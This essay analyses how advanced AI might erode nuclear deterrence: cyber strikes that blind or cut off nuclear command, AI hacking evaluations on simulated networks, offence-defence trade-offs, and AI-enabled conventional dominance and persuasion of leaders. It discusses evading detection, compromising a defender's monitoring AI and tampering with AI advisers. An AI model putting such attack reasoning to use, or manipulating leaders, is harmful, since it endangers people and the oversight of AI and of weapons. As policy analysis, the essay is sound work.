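A missile that survives a first strike does no harm if its crew never receives an order to fire. Cutting a rival's leaders off from their weapons would leave the attacker with fewer missiles to intercept, and it would require no new satellites or rockets. It also depends on breaking into computer networks, which AI systems have recently learned to do.

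### From warning to launch order

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of more than 150 systems. They include satellites that look for the heat of a missile launch, early-warning radars, detectors for nuclear explosions, fixed and mobile command centres, and the links between them.

In the United States, satellites detect an enemy missile launch first, and radars pick up the missiles minutes later as they climb above the horizon. Officers at a command centre judge whether the satellite and radar data agree. If they do, the president confers with advisers, chooses from a set of prepared plans and proves his identity with a code. A command post then sends a short encrypted order, and each crew checks that it is genuine before firing. Outsiders know less about the Russian and Chinese procedures, but there too a warning has to pass from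 sensors to a leader, and an order from the leader to the crews.

### Blinding, cutting off and disabling

An attacker could try to stop a rival's warning system from showing incoming missiles. This helps only against a state that would launch on warning, because a state that plans to wait for the first explosion doesn't need the system to know it has been attacked. A satellite that suddenly went silent would cause alarm, so the attacker would want the system to keep showing that no missiles were coming. Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, did something similar on a small scale. It showed the plant's operators normal readings while the machines broke, even though the plant had no connection to the internet. To do the same to Russia, an attacker would have to fool satellites and radars of different designs at the same time.

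Cutting off launch orders would prevent a nuclear strike by any state whose crews cannot fire without them. Accidents show that a small fault can disrupt launch control. In October 2010 a hardware failure at a base in Wyoming cut American launch crews off from 50 missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force said that a backup airborne command post could still have launched them.

The attacker could also try to disable the weapons, for example by corrupting a missile's guidance computer. Each type of missile would need its own attack, probably prepared years ahead through a supplier or a maintenance crew. The attacker would learn only at launch whether it had worked. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that the United States had tried to sabotage North Korean missile tests by cyber and electronic means. Many tests failed, but outside experts could not tell how many failures were due to sabotage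 and how many to poor engineering.

### Why delay is easier than prevention

Winter-Levy suggests that a cyber attack might give an attacker time to carry out the rest of a first strike. Delaying a launch order is much easier than blocking it for good, because engineers start repairing the links at once and crews try other routes. Suppose the victim has a 10% chance each hour of getting a launch order through by some route. The chance that its forces are still cut off is then about 95% after half an hour, 8% after a day, and one in 2,000 after three days.

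A half-hour delay could help the attacker a great deal. By the rough estimate given earlier for a strike on silos, Russian leaders would have about 11 minutes to spare if the United States attacked with long-range missiles fired from its own territory. A 15-minute delay would use up that margin. The United States could then add its 400 silo-based missiles to the first strike instead of relying on the few hundred warheads aboard submarines on patrol.

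Mobile launchers are vulnerable to delay in the same way. A crew that leaves its garrison half an hour before the warheads land might force the attacker to cover almost 2,000 square kilometres of open country with warheads. If the order to leave arrives half an hour late, one strike on the garrison could hit all nine launchers of a Russian regiment.

Delay could also help missile defence. If orders reached the surviving launchers one at a time, the launches might be spread over many minutes, which would require far fewer orbital interceptors than a salvo. Submarines would be an exception, because a submarine needs only one order to fire all its missiles.

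Delaying launch orders helps an attacker least against submarines. In Stefanick's search model, an extra day of searching improves the chance of finding any particular submarine by less than 2%. The attacker would need to cut off orders for months or already be following the submarines.

### What AI systems could do by December 2026

The fullest public record of AI hacking ability comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. It gives models self-contained hacking tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length was doubling every eight months according to its November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months according to its February 2026 estimate. Over two years, the first rate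 would multiply the length by eight and the second by about 34.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI had put the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes under the same limits, but Mythos Preview completed all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure such models properly. AISI warns that the exact rate is uncertain because it has only those six long tasks and has timed few people on them.

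AISI also builds "ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to attack from end to end. In spring 2026, a version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on one range in six of ten attempts and completed a second range in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and rated it "Critical" for cyber security, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the rating means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The security company Irregular tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation on real, current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared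 with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

The newest result, from 1 December, is on Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI spent five months building. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

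### How far the tests resemble nuclear command

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists limitations of the Zero Energy test. The network ran automatic protection software, but no security team, human or AI, was watching it. AISI had switched off one of Windows's built-in defences because it did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The models also only had to recover one administrator's credential. A deputy technical chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided.

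The test may also understate what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner could improve them. The models were tested without the safeguards that the public versions carry, but a government using its own country's models could presumably have them removed too.

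The range runs entirely on its owner's premises, without cloud services, which makes it slightly more like a nuclear command network than most company networks are. It matters much more that the range has no security team and that the models began with a connection to the target. An attacker on nuclear command might spend years getting a first foothold on a network with no outside connection. No public test covers equipment built for one military purpose, or old analogue equipment that software cannot reach. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one of its nuclear command systems until 2019. Replacing such equipment makes the system faster and more reliable, but also gives a hacker more to attack.

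### A "splendid first cyber strike"

The case for a disabling strike starts with the number of hackers AI could supply. Mitre asked what Washington would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as able as the top 1% of humans. The "splendid first cyber strike" he describes would destroy a rival's ability to retaliate by cyber means, and it depends on something like that workforce. With it, a state could examine every system in a rival's government, army, power grid and banks at once, whereas today's agencies have to choose a few.

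Michael Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber weapons have rarely had more than tactical effects because attackers could not predict what their operations would do, struggled with complicated secrecy rules, and had too few experts. He expects AI to help mainly by relieving the shortage of experts. That could be enough for attacks on a rival's economy, because sloppy, unpredictable attacks on thousands of organisations would still do enormous harm. Hackers using AI have already disrupted some of the British welfare ministry's online services for days. But an attacker striking nuclear command has to know beforehand what the attack will do, and having more hackers does not directly provide that knowledge.

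Winter-Levy names three obstacles to a cyber attack on nuclear command. States spend heavily on defending these networks, which have several communication routes that use different radio frequencies and software. The attacker would probably need to stay hidden inside them for a long time, and if the victim discovered the intruder, it might think a first strike had begun. The attacker also cannot test its software on the real target, only on a model built from what it knows about some of the most secret systems in the world.

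The longer an intruder has to stay in a network, the more likely it is to be found. If the victim has a 2% chance each week of noticing an intruder, the intruder has a 35% chance of staying hidden for a year. If the attacker needs to stay inside five separate networks with the same odds, the chance that all five intrusions go unnoticed is about 0.5%. AI could shorten the attacker's wait by doing in days preparation that used to take months. But AI's ability to avoid detection seems to be improving more slowly than its ability to break in. On Irregular's evasion exercises, Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%, while on finding and exploiting flaws the score rose from 85% to 100%.

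The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer described a more general limit, the "subversive trilemma", in a 2021 article. He argues that an attacker who gains speed, intensity of effects or control over an operation tends to lose some of the other two. His evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. An attack on the power grid in 2015 was well controlled, but it took a long time to prepare and left more than 200,000 customers without electricity for only a few hours. NotPetya, malicious software released in 2017, did far more damage, but it spread out of Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

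A cyber attack on nuclear command needs great intensity and almost perfect control. A state planning one in peacetime could sacrifice speed more easily than either of these, but a slow operation gives the target more time to discover it, and the target keeps changing its equipment. Whether AI would ease this trade-off between speed, intensity and control is an open question. Automation should make operations faster, but it is harder to see how it would give an attacker control inside a system the attacker has never been able to study whole.

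### When both sides have AI

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects nine arguments that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concludes that the subject is too complex for a single answer. Several other groups expect the balance to change over time. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged in 2026 that AI would probably favour attackers in the near term. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects attackers to gain in the short term and defenders in the long term. It cites Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which used its own AI agents to help detect intruding agents almost immediately.

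*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, gives one reason AI could favor attackers: the most capable AI needs so much computing power that defenders may be unable to afford it for everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. This is a serious problem for a hospital or a bank. It should matter much less for nuclear command, which is small compared with a national economy and has priority in the budget. Ten thousand runs at the price of a typical Zero Energy attack would cost about $1.7 million. The defender also has the plans and the source code, which the attacker would have to steal or guess.

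AI could therefore remove many flaws before an attacker found them. How many it would have to remove depends on the number of separate networks that can carry an order. The table below assumes that the attacker has a 5% chance of finding and using any given flaw, needs one flaw per network, and has to break every network:

| Usable flaws in each network | Chance of breaking one network | All of three | All of five |
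|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 30 | 79% | 48% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.01% | below 0.001% |

Removing 90% of the flaws would protect a set of five networks fairly well but leave a single network in serious danger. With 100 flaws in each, extra networks add almost no protection. These calculations assume that the networks have nothing in common, and a shared component, such as one encryption chip used everywhere, would undo most of the benefit. They also leave out spies and bribed technicians. The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US military use AI to strengthen its "cyber resilience", meaning its ability to keep working after an intrusion.

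The defender's own AI can also weaken its defences. Another report from CSET warns that AI components often have vulnerabilities of their own and can concentrate too much control in one place, and that removing manual controls could make a system less resilient under attack. It argues that defenders could nevertheless gain more than attackers if AI does the routine work reliably, because defenders can delay an intruder. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that the US Department of Defense has begun adding AI to the cyber security of its nuclear command, though nuclear operations are not its priority for AI.

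### A rival whose AI is far behind

A state without comparable AI could not search its own systems for flaws as thoroughly as the attacker does, and it might never know what it had missed. This is the strongest argument that a cyber strike could succeed, but it depends on a large gap in AI capability, and in hacking that gap has so far been small. The National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI, puts openly available models four to six months behind the best, and expects models comparable to Astra to become available to everyone during 2027. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025. Pimpale forecasts that Russia would rely on open models several years behind the best, a much longer lag than current figures suggest.

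The lag could grow again. AISI cautions that its measurement predates the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and companies or governments might stop releasing their best models openly. Even a six-month lead may be useful to an attacker if the victim takes years to replace its equipment. But a state that is behind in AI can respond without it, by taking command links off shared networks, going back to dedicated cables, paper codes and couriers, and giving more people the authority to fire. These measures would leave the attacker's software with fewer systems to run on, but they would make command slower or less tightly controlled, and the last would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

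An attacker with a large lead also could not easily tell whether its rival had missed an intrusion or had noticed it and quietly built another communication route.

### Retaliation after the leaders are gone

Several governments have prepared for an attack that kills their leaders or cuts them off, which strategists call decapitation. The best-known system for this is Russia's Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand". Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that the national leadership had been destroyed. But according to David Hoffman's history of the late Cold War, *The Dead Hand*, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system and then built one that left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker. Those officers could act only if the leadership had switched the system on in a crisis, contact with the leaders had failed, and sensors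 had detected nuclear explosions. They would then launch command rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty.

To defeat Perimeter, an attacker would have to disable the command rockets, or the receivers on every missile, as well as the ordinary command links. It might instead try to falsify the sensor readings so that they showed no attack. But once the system is on, cutting contact with Moscow meets one of the conditions for retaliation.

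Britain relies on the crews of its four missile submarines, one of which is always at sea. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" for each submarine. If the commander concludes, after a set of checks, that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter and follows its instructions, which may be to retaliate. The crews can fire without a code from shore, so a hacker cannot stop them by blocking one, and a long silence from home is one of the things that would lead a commander to open the letter. Each new prime minister destroys the previous one's letters unread, so an attacker cannot know what they say.

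American submarine crews, by contrast, have needed a code sent from outside the boat before they can fire since the late 1990s. This guards against a rogue crew but makes the boats depend on communications. The United States compensates with aircraft that can transmit launch orders to submarines and silos if command posts on the ground are destroyed. These aircraft are hard to track because the curvature of the Earth hides them from distant radar. Winter-Levy expects them and the deepest bunkers, some of which are 700 metres underground, to remain survivable even if AI considerably improves an attacker's weapons.

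Leaders can also authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cuts them off from the capital. Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower gave certain senior commanders this authority in the late 1950s. Delegation is the cheapest remedy for a weak command network, but leaders like it least. Of the three large powers, China is probably the most vulnerable to a loss of communications, because it has long put political control first and its crews would need an order even to fit most of the warheads to missiles. How Beijing would command submarines that carry warheads on patrol is not publicly known.

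### A threat that loses its force when spoken

A state that could silence a rival's nuclear command with planted software would struggle to get its way by threatening to use it, as the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay explained in their 2017 article *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. Nuclear threats work because the other side can see the weapons. A cyber weapon of this kind works only while the target does not know about it, since a target that learned of the flaw would fix it. The state therefore cannot reveal its advantage, and its rival, which still trusts its own missiles, has no reason to back down.

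A secret ability to disable a rival's nuclear command by cyber attack makes war more likely in a crisis. The state with this ability believes it can stand firm because of it, while its rival, unaware of the threat, trusts its nuclear arsenal. Both may push further than they would if they knew the same facts. Gartzke and Lindsay think the danger is greatest when a strong state confronts a much weaker one, because the strong state has the best chance of making the attack work and is most tempted to rely on it.

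A large AI lead might weaken this argument in one respect. The argument concerns rare secrets that each lose their value when revealed. If a state's AI could find new flaws on demand, the state could show a rival one intrusion, let it repair the damage, and then show it another. After several rounds, the rival might well believe that its command would fail in a war. But it would also have had several warnings, and could respond by disconnecting everything it could and telling its submarine captains what to do if they lost radio contact.

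## Conventional superiority that leaves the nuclear deterrent intact

A state with a large AI lead could leave its rival's nuclear weapons alone and seek superiority in all other areas of warfare. This subnuclear dominance does not require sensors that can detect submerged submarines or missile interceptors in orbit. Mistakes are also less dangerous, because an army can attack any tanks it missed the next day, while an attacker that misses ten nuclear launchers may lose ten cities. The value of this superiority depends on how much a nuclear-armed rival would give up before threatening to use its weapons.

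### Cheap aircraft against good ones

An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and its owner can store it for years like a missile and accept losing it. Burdette and colleagues at RAND expect AI to make such aircraft cheaper and more capable. They estimate that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost about a fifth as much as China's crewed J-20, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*.

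To work out how numbers trade against quality, the RAND researchers use a law that the engineer Frederick Lanchester formulated during the First World War. If every aircraft can shoot at any enemy aircraft, a force of $N$ aircraft, each of quality $q$, has a fighting strength of

$$S = qN^2.$$

A larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets, so its strength grows with the square of its numbers. In the study's example, 300 excellent autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, meet 950 simpler ones. The strengths are $9 \times 300^2 = 810{,}000$ and $950^2 = 902{,}500$, so the simpler force wins, with about 300 aircraft surviving. If the better fighters cost 4.7 times as much apiece, the simpler force also costs about a third less. In general, cheaper aircraft give more strength for the money when the price ratio is greater than the square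 root of the quality ratio. At a price ratio of 4.7, the expensive fighter has to be more than 22 times as good to be worth buying.

The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet fought the propeller-driven American P-51. The researchers think that is probably about the largest advantage one side can hold over a sophisticated opponent. But it is a single case, and the people who expect the most from AI expect it to create a larger one.

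The square law can also overstate the larger force's advantage. According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a force twice as large was only twice as powerful before machine guns and modern artillery. Air combat could move back towards that older rule if only a few aircraft can reach the fight at a time. Strength would then be $qN$, and the 300 good fighters would beat the 950 cheap ones by 2,700 to 950. In a fight over Taiwan, China could use many short-range drones that the United States could not, because the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, while the nearest large American air base, on Okinawa, is some 600 kilometres from Taiwan.

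Uncrewed combat aircraft may not be cheap. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines the long rise in fighter prices, which the aerospace executive Norman Augustine noticed decades ago. In 2004 Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon comptroller, was puzzled that computer-aided design and manufacturing had not at least held prices level. Part of the explanation is that few defence companies are left, many contracts reimburse whatever the maker spends, and the Pentagon sets elaborate requirements. Better AI would not remove any of these causes. The US Air Force hopes to buy thousands of uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft, but according to an essay in War on the Rocks, it is "exceedingly improbable" that the first batch will be enough for an air war with China this decade. The Air Force chose a fairly complex design, and combat flight software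 still perceives its surroundings poorly, lacks training data and is easy to fool.

If factories could build more factories, as in the boldest forecasts, these objections would matter much less. For now, China is the country best placed to make cheap drones in bulk, and its companies already make most of the world's small commercial drones.

### RAND's four competitions

Competition over aircraft numbers is one of four competitions that Burdette and six co-authors examined in a January 2026 study of how each would change once human brainpower no longer limited what a military could do.

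| Competition | What they expect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity against quality | Quantity could gain a significant edge, though the most advanced weapons keep important roles | Uncrewed weapons become accurate, cheap and expendable |
| Hiding against finding | Hiders can keep the contest open if they invest in deception | AI can run decoys as well as look for them |
| Centralised against decentralised command | A hybrid called mission command stays best: senior leaders set objectives, and local units decide how to reach them | Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not |
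| Cyber offence against cyber defence | Defenders gain in the long term, but attackers always keep some ability to get in | AI can find flaws before anyone installs the software |

To hide forces, they propose what they call "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move troops while satellites were out of view and occasionally reveal a real unit to add to the confusion. Geist, one of the co-authors, has also done work on deception that bears on mobile launchers. On command, the researchers don't expect an AI general to run everything from headquarters or swarms to run themselves, because better reasoning at headquarters does not reveal what a unit under jamming has just seen. On cyber defence, they warn that an enemy who takes over the AI monitoring a network also controls the network.

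These judgements assume a capable opponent. Burdette and colleagues advise the United States to plan for "sophisticated and adaptive adversaries" and warn against hoping for an unassailable lead in AI. Their results therefore apply to a contest between states that can both buy robots and run deception software. They are much less informative about an opponent that is years behind, which could still buy decoys but would have to direct them with worse software than the attacker was using to see through them. The researchers also call their assessment preliminary. ScienceBlog reports that the cheaper swarm wins "every time", but RAND's own summary says that quantity "could" gain an edge.

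If they are right, a great power that led another in AI would have to keep paying to maintain its advantage. They also think organisation may matter more than algorithms. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses the case of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks the American military must get through.

### Faster planning and the value of judgement

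AI may also let a commander plan faster than the enemy can react. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes AI that combines intelligence and recommends actions, cutting decision time from days to minutes. It argues that the American staff system, which dates from Napoleon's era, is too slow to use such AI. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system had to build courses of action, the alternative plans a staff gives its commander. After one Air Force experiment that year, a general reported that software had produced ten such plans in about eight seconds, while a human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's plans would not have worked.

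*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) treats AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. A Georgia Tech article on their work divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement about which action best serves one's goals, and the action itself. When the price of one input falls, the inputs used with it become more valuable. Cheaper prediction therefore raises the value of good data and clear judgement, both of which tend to be scarce in war.

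If software predicted the positions of a thousand enemy vehicles overnight, the commander would still have to decide which to destroy, and whether to spare one parked beside a radar that also warns of nuclear attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies that adopt AI to become more complicated, and their enemies to attack the data and the people making the judgements. They predict "significant uncertainty, organizational friction, and chronic controversy" rather than rapid robotic wars and decisive shifts in power. In *Fighting with Data* (2026), Pfaff similarly expects the advantage to go to whoever turns data into understanding, not whoever processes the most. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that interference with military AI could undermine stability between states.

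Their article predates AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and judgement may not stay human. If a system chose better plans than any general, commanders would be tempted to let it choose. But two parts of the argument would still hold. There are almost no data on how leaders behave close to nuclear war, and a more accurate forecast does not settle how much risk of nuclear war a government should accept for a given gain. A state that wants subnuclear dominance has to decide how much risk to accept over and over.

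### Pressure in small steps

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a state might use its superiority without fighting a decisive battle. It would build a large conventional and industrial advantage and then use salami-slicing, demanding one concession at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war. In the essay's example, the United States wants Taiwan to become independent of China. It gradually builds overwhelming conventional forces while its propaganda persuades the Chinese elite that a war over Taiwan would end in an embarrassing defeat. Deniable, automated "grey zone" attacks also slow China's factories, economic growth and military research. Each setback widens the American advantage and makes the next demand harder to refuse.

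According to the essay, nobody can easily predict which demand will make a leader escalate. His decision depends on how he sees the survival of his regime, on domestic politics and even on personal honour, so he might tolerate great harm or react violently to something small. If each of 50 steps carried an independent 1% risk of nuclear use, the risk over the whole campaign would be about 39%. At 0.1% per step, it would still be about 5%.

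Splitting a demand into 50 parts therefore helps only if each part carries much less than a fiftieth of the original risk, or if the state making the demands can see trouble coming and stop. Either is possible. Few leaders would start a nuclear war over a single factory fire of uncertain cause. But after 20 such fires the victim's intelligence services would see a pattern, and the attacker could no longer plausibly deny responsibility. A leader who recognises salami-slicing also has a reason to draw the line early, over something trivial, because he expects to be weaker later.

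The essay suggests a slower process for Russia. The United States and China could outgrow it until its only remaining influence came from nuclear weapons, which are a poor tool for everyday bargaining. Russia might then collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did.

The Soviet Union collapsed with more than 30,000 nuclear warheads, which shows that an arsenal does not protect a regime from its own population or elites. But a wide economic gap evidently does not bring down a nuclear state on a predictable schedule. By American estimates at the time, the Soviet economy was about half the size of America's, while Russia's today is about a fifteenth, and Russia has not collapsed. A collapse would not be safe for the winner either, since in 1991 four new states had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory.

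### Persuading a leader who has an AI adviser

Pressure in small steps would work better if the stronger state could also influence the people deciding how to respond. The essayist expects superhuman AI to be superhumanly persuasive and able to run massive information campaigns tailored to each target. He expects this to be very effective against an unaided person. He is less sure that it would sway leaders on their most vital decisions, and he tentatively expects AI advisers to prevent arbitrary manipulation, because a leader would trust his own adviser more than a stranger's message and the adviser would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

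That advantage disappears when the persuasive claim is true. If China really would lose a war over Taiwan, an honest adviser in Beijing would confirm the American propaganda. So AI persuasion might be most effective when the stronger side has little need for it. And a leader convinced that his conventional forces were hopeless might rely more on nuclear threats, which is the opposite of what the persuader wanted.

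The defence also assumes that the adviser is loyal. A state without a strong AI industry would have to run its advisers on somebody else's models, and it might struggle to detect tampering by the maker. Some leaders, however, are hard to reach. The Kremlin says President Putin does not own a smartphone, so a campaign aimed at him would have to go through aides who have their own motives for what they tell him.

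### The ceiling that nuclear weapons set

The main reply to the idea of subnuclear dominance comes from the tradition of the deterrence theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy summarises it as an upper bound on coercion. A state that tries to coerce a nuclear-armed rival over its territorial integrity or the survival of its regime risks nuclear escalation, even with superior conventional forces. Nuclear weapons do not, however, end pressure between states or the risk of war.

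North Korea is the most extreme test. Going by the South Korean central bank's estimate of North Korea's economy, the American economy was roughly 900 times as large in 2024. UN sanctions, enforced by China, cut North Korean exports by about 90 percent between 2016 and 2018, and President Trump met Kim Jong Un three times in 2018 and 2019. North Korea kept its weapons anyway. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 10 warheads in 2016 and about 50 in 2025.

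This bears on the claim that the United States could outgrow Russia. If the American economy grew by 30% a year, an extraordinary rate, and Russia's by 2%, the gap between them would take about 17 years to become as wide as the current gap between the United States and North Korea. The essayist points out that China has implicit influence over North Korea through imports of coal and food. But neither that influence nor the economic gap with the United States has disarmed North Korea, and China, which has its own border to protect, also helps keep the regime alive.

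Conventional weapons can also deter a stronger state. In 1994, before North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, the Clinton administration considered bombing its main reactor but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could shell Seoul.

The war in Ukraine shows that a nuclear arsenal can limit what a conventionally stronger side will do, and that the limit can shift. NATO's members spent about $1.5 trillion on defence in 2024, ten times the $149 billion that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates Russia spent. But in March 2022 they refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and President Biden said that the United States would not "fight the third World War in Ukraine". The United States sent weapons in stages. Guided rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres arrived in mid-2022 and missiles with twice that range in autumn 2023, and in November 2024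 Washington let Ukraine fire 300-kilometre missiles into Russia. By then, Ukrainian troops had occupied part of Russia's Kursk region for three months. Each of these steps looked dangerous beforehand, but Russia did not respond to any of them with nuclear weapons.

Supporters of the small-steps argument can fairly cite this as evidence. But Russia may have come close to using nuclear weapons. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) reports that in autumn 2022, when Russian forces were retreating, American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine at 50%. NATO also never sought the kind of result that dominance implies. Its forces did not fight, and Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine after more than $65 billion in American military aid.

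Conventional superiority can fail to achieve a state's aims even against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Scharre (2026), in *خسارة حرب المستقبل* ("Losing the War of the Future"), an Arabic translation of his essay, counts more than 13,000 American strikes on Iran in the 39 days from 28 February to 8 April 2026. In that time Iran fired over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region and killed seven American service members, and it still controlled the Strait of Hormuz when he wrote. Scharre, a former Pentagon official, concludes that the United States did not achieve its aims. He also expects drones and AI to spread to weaker states in a way that stealth aircraft and precision weapons did not. Some of the limit on what a dominant state can extract from a nuclear-armed rival therefore probably comes from the ordinary difficulty of coercing another government, rather than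 from the rival's nuclear weapons.

### Where the ceiling would be in a war over Taiwan

Taiwan is a hard case because Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory, while Washington has strong interests there but no territorial claim. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but the US Department of Defense judged in its 2024 report on China's military that Beijing would probably consider breaking that promise if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival.

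If the United States had the AI lead and used swarms of cheap drones to sink a Chinese invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait, China would lose ships and perhaps tens of thousands of soldiers, but it would govern the same territory as before. This is probably the largest American victory that stays below the ceiling, if the Party could survive the humiliation. Striking the ports and missile bases that supplied the invasion would be riskier, since some of China's regional missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Using the victory to make Taiwan formally independent, which is the essayist's own example of incremental pressure, would be the riskiest, since China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law authorises "non-peaceful means" to prevent it.

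War games support this ordering only loosely. Researchers from CSIS and MIT ran a Taiwan war game 15 times for a 2024 study, and the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the Chinese invasion was failing. But the players were American experts guessing at Chinese decisions, and no game can reproduce a Chinese leader's fear for himself after a defeat.

AI would not necessarily move the threshold for nuclear use. Participants in the exercises behind the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* thought that the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties mattered, and that the use of AI did not in itself make nuclear use more likely. But they worried that its speed and opacity would leave more room for misjudgement. Destroying the invasion fleet in two days rather than two months would do about as much damage, but would give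 Chinese leaders much less time to accept the loss and find a way to explain it.

The limit on what conventional superiority could achieve would be different if China had the lead. Conquering Taiwan would threaten neither American territory nor the American government, and the United States has had no treaty obligation to defend the island since 1980. To deter an invasion with nuclear weapons, Washington would have to threaten to start a nuclear war with a state that could retaliate, over an island that matters more to China than to the United States. Chinese leaders with clear conventional superiority might well decide that Washington was bluffing.

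## What information superiority has and has not achieved in war

The cases for subnuclear dominance and for a disarming strike both assume that the side that knows more and decides faster will win. This assumption has been tested in several wars where one side could read the other's messages, watch its vehicles or find its leaders.

The British military historian John Keegan argued in his 2003 book *Intelligence in War* that an information advantage helps but seldom decides the outcome. He thought that fighting decides it and that "willpower always counts for more than foreknowledge". Warner, in a review of the book, accepts this but objects that Keegan leaves out the intelligence that heads of government use to set policy. Elder (2006) replies in "Intelligence in War: It Can Be Decisive" with five battles in which he thinks good intelligence decided the result. The side with the better intelligence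 won all five, so these battles can show that intelligence sometimes decides a battle but not how often.

### Midway

In spring 1942 Japan planned to attack Midway, an American-held atoll north-west of Hawaii, and destroy the US carriers that came to defend it. American codebreakers worked out which ships were coming and when, but knew the target only by the code letters AF. Elder writes that Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, expected an attack on Oahu. To identify AF, the codebreakers arranged for Midway to send an unencrypted report that its water plant had broken down. They soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

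Nimitz sent three carriers to wait north of Midway. On 4 June American dive bombers wrecked three Japanese carriers within minutes and hit a fourth later that day. Japan lost four of its six fleet carriers, and the United States lost one.

Elder concludes that foreknowledge was the most decisive factor at Midway. Keegan thinks the Americans nearly lost. He writes that the American carriers would have burned instead if the leader of one bomber group had had a little less intuition and the Japanese admiral a little more resolve. Both judgements can be right, because codebreaking let Nimitz ambush the Japanese at nearly even strength, and he could still have lost. The historian Raymond Carr, also reviewing Keegan, adds that American industrial power would eventually have won the war anyway.

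At Midway, Nimitz had about the same kinds of ships and aircraft as his enemy, and his pilots still had to search for the Japanese fleet. A state with a very large AI lead might know where every ship was and have better weapons too, so Midway may understate what such a state could do.

### The Battle of the Atlantic

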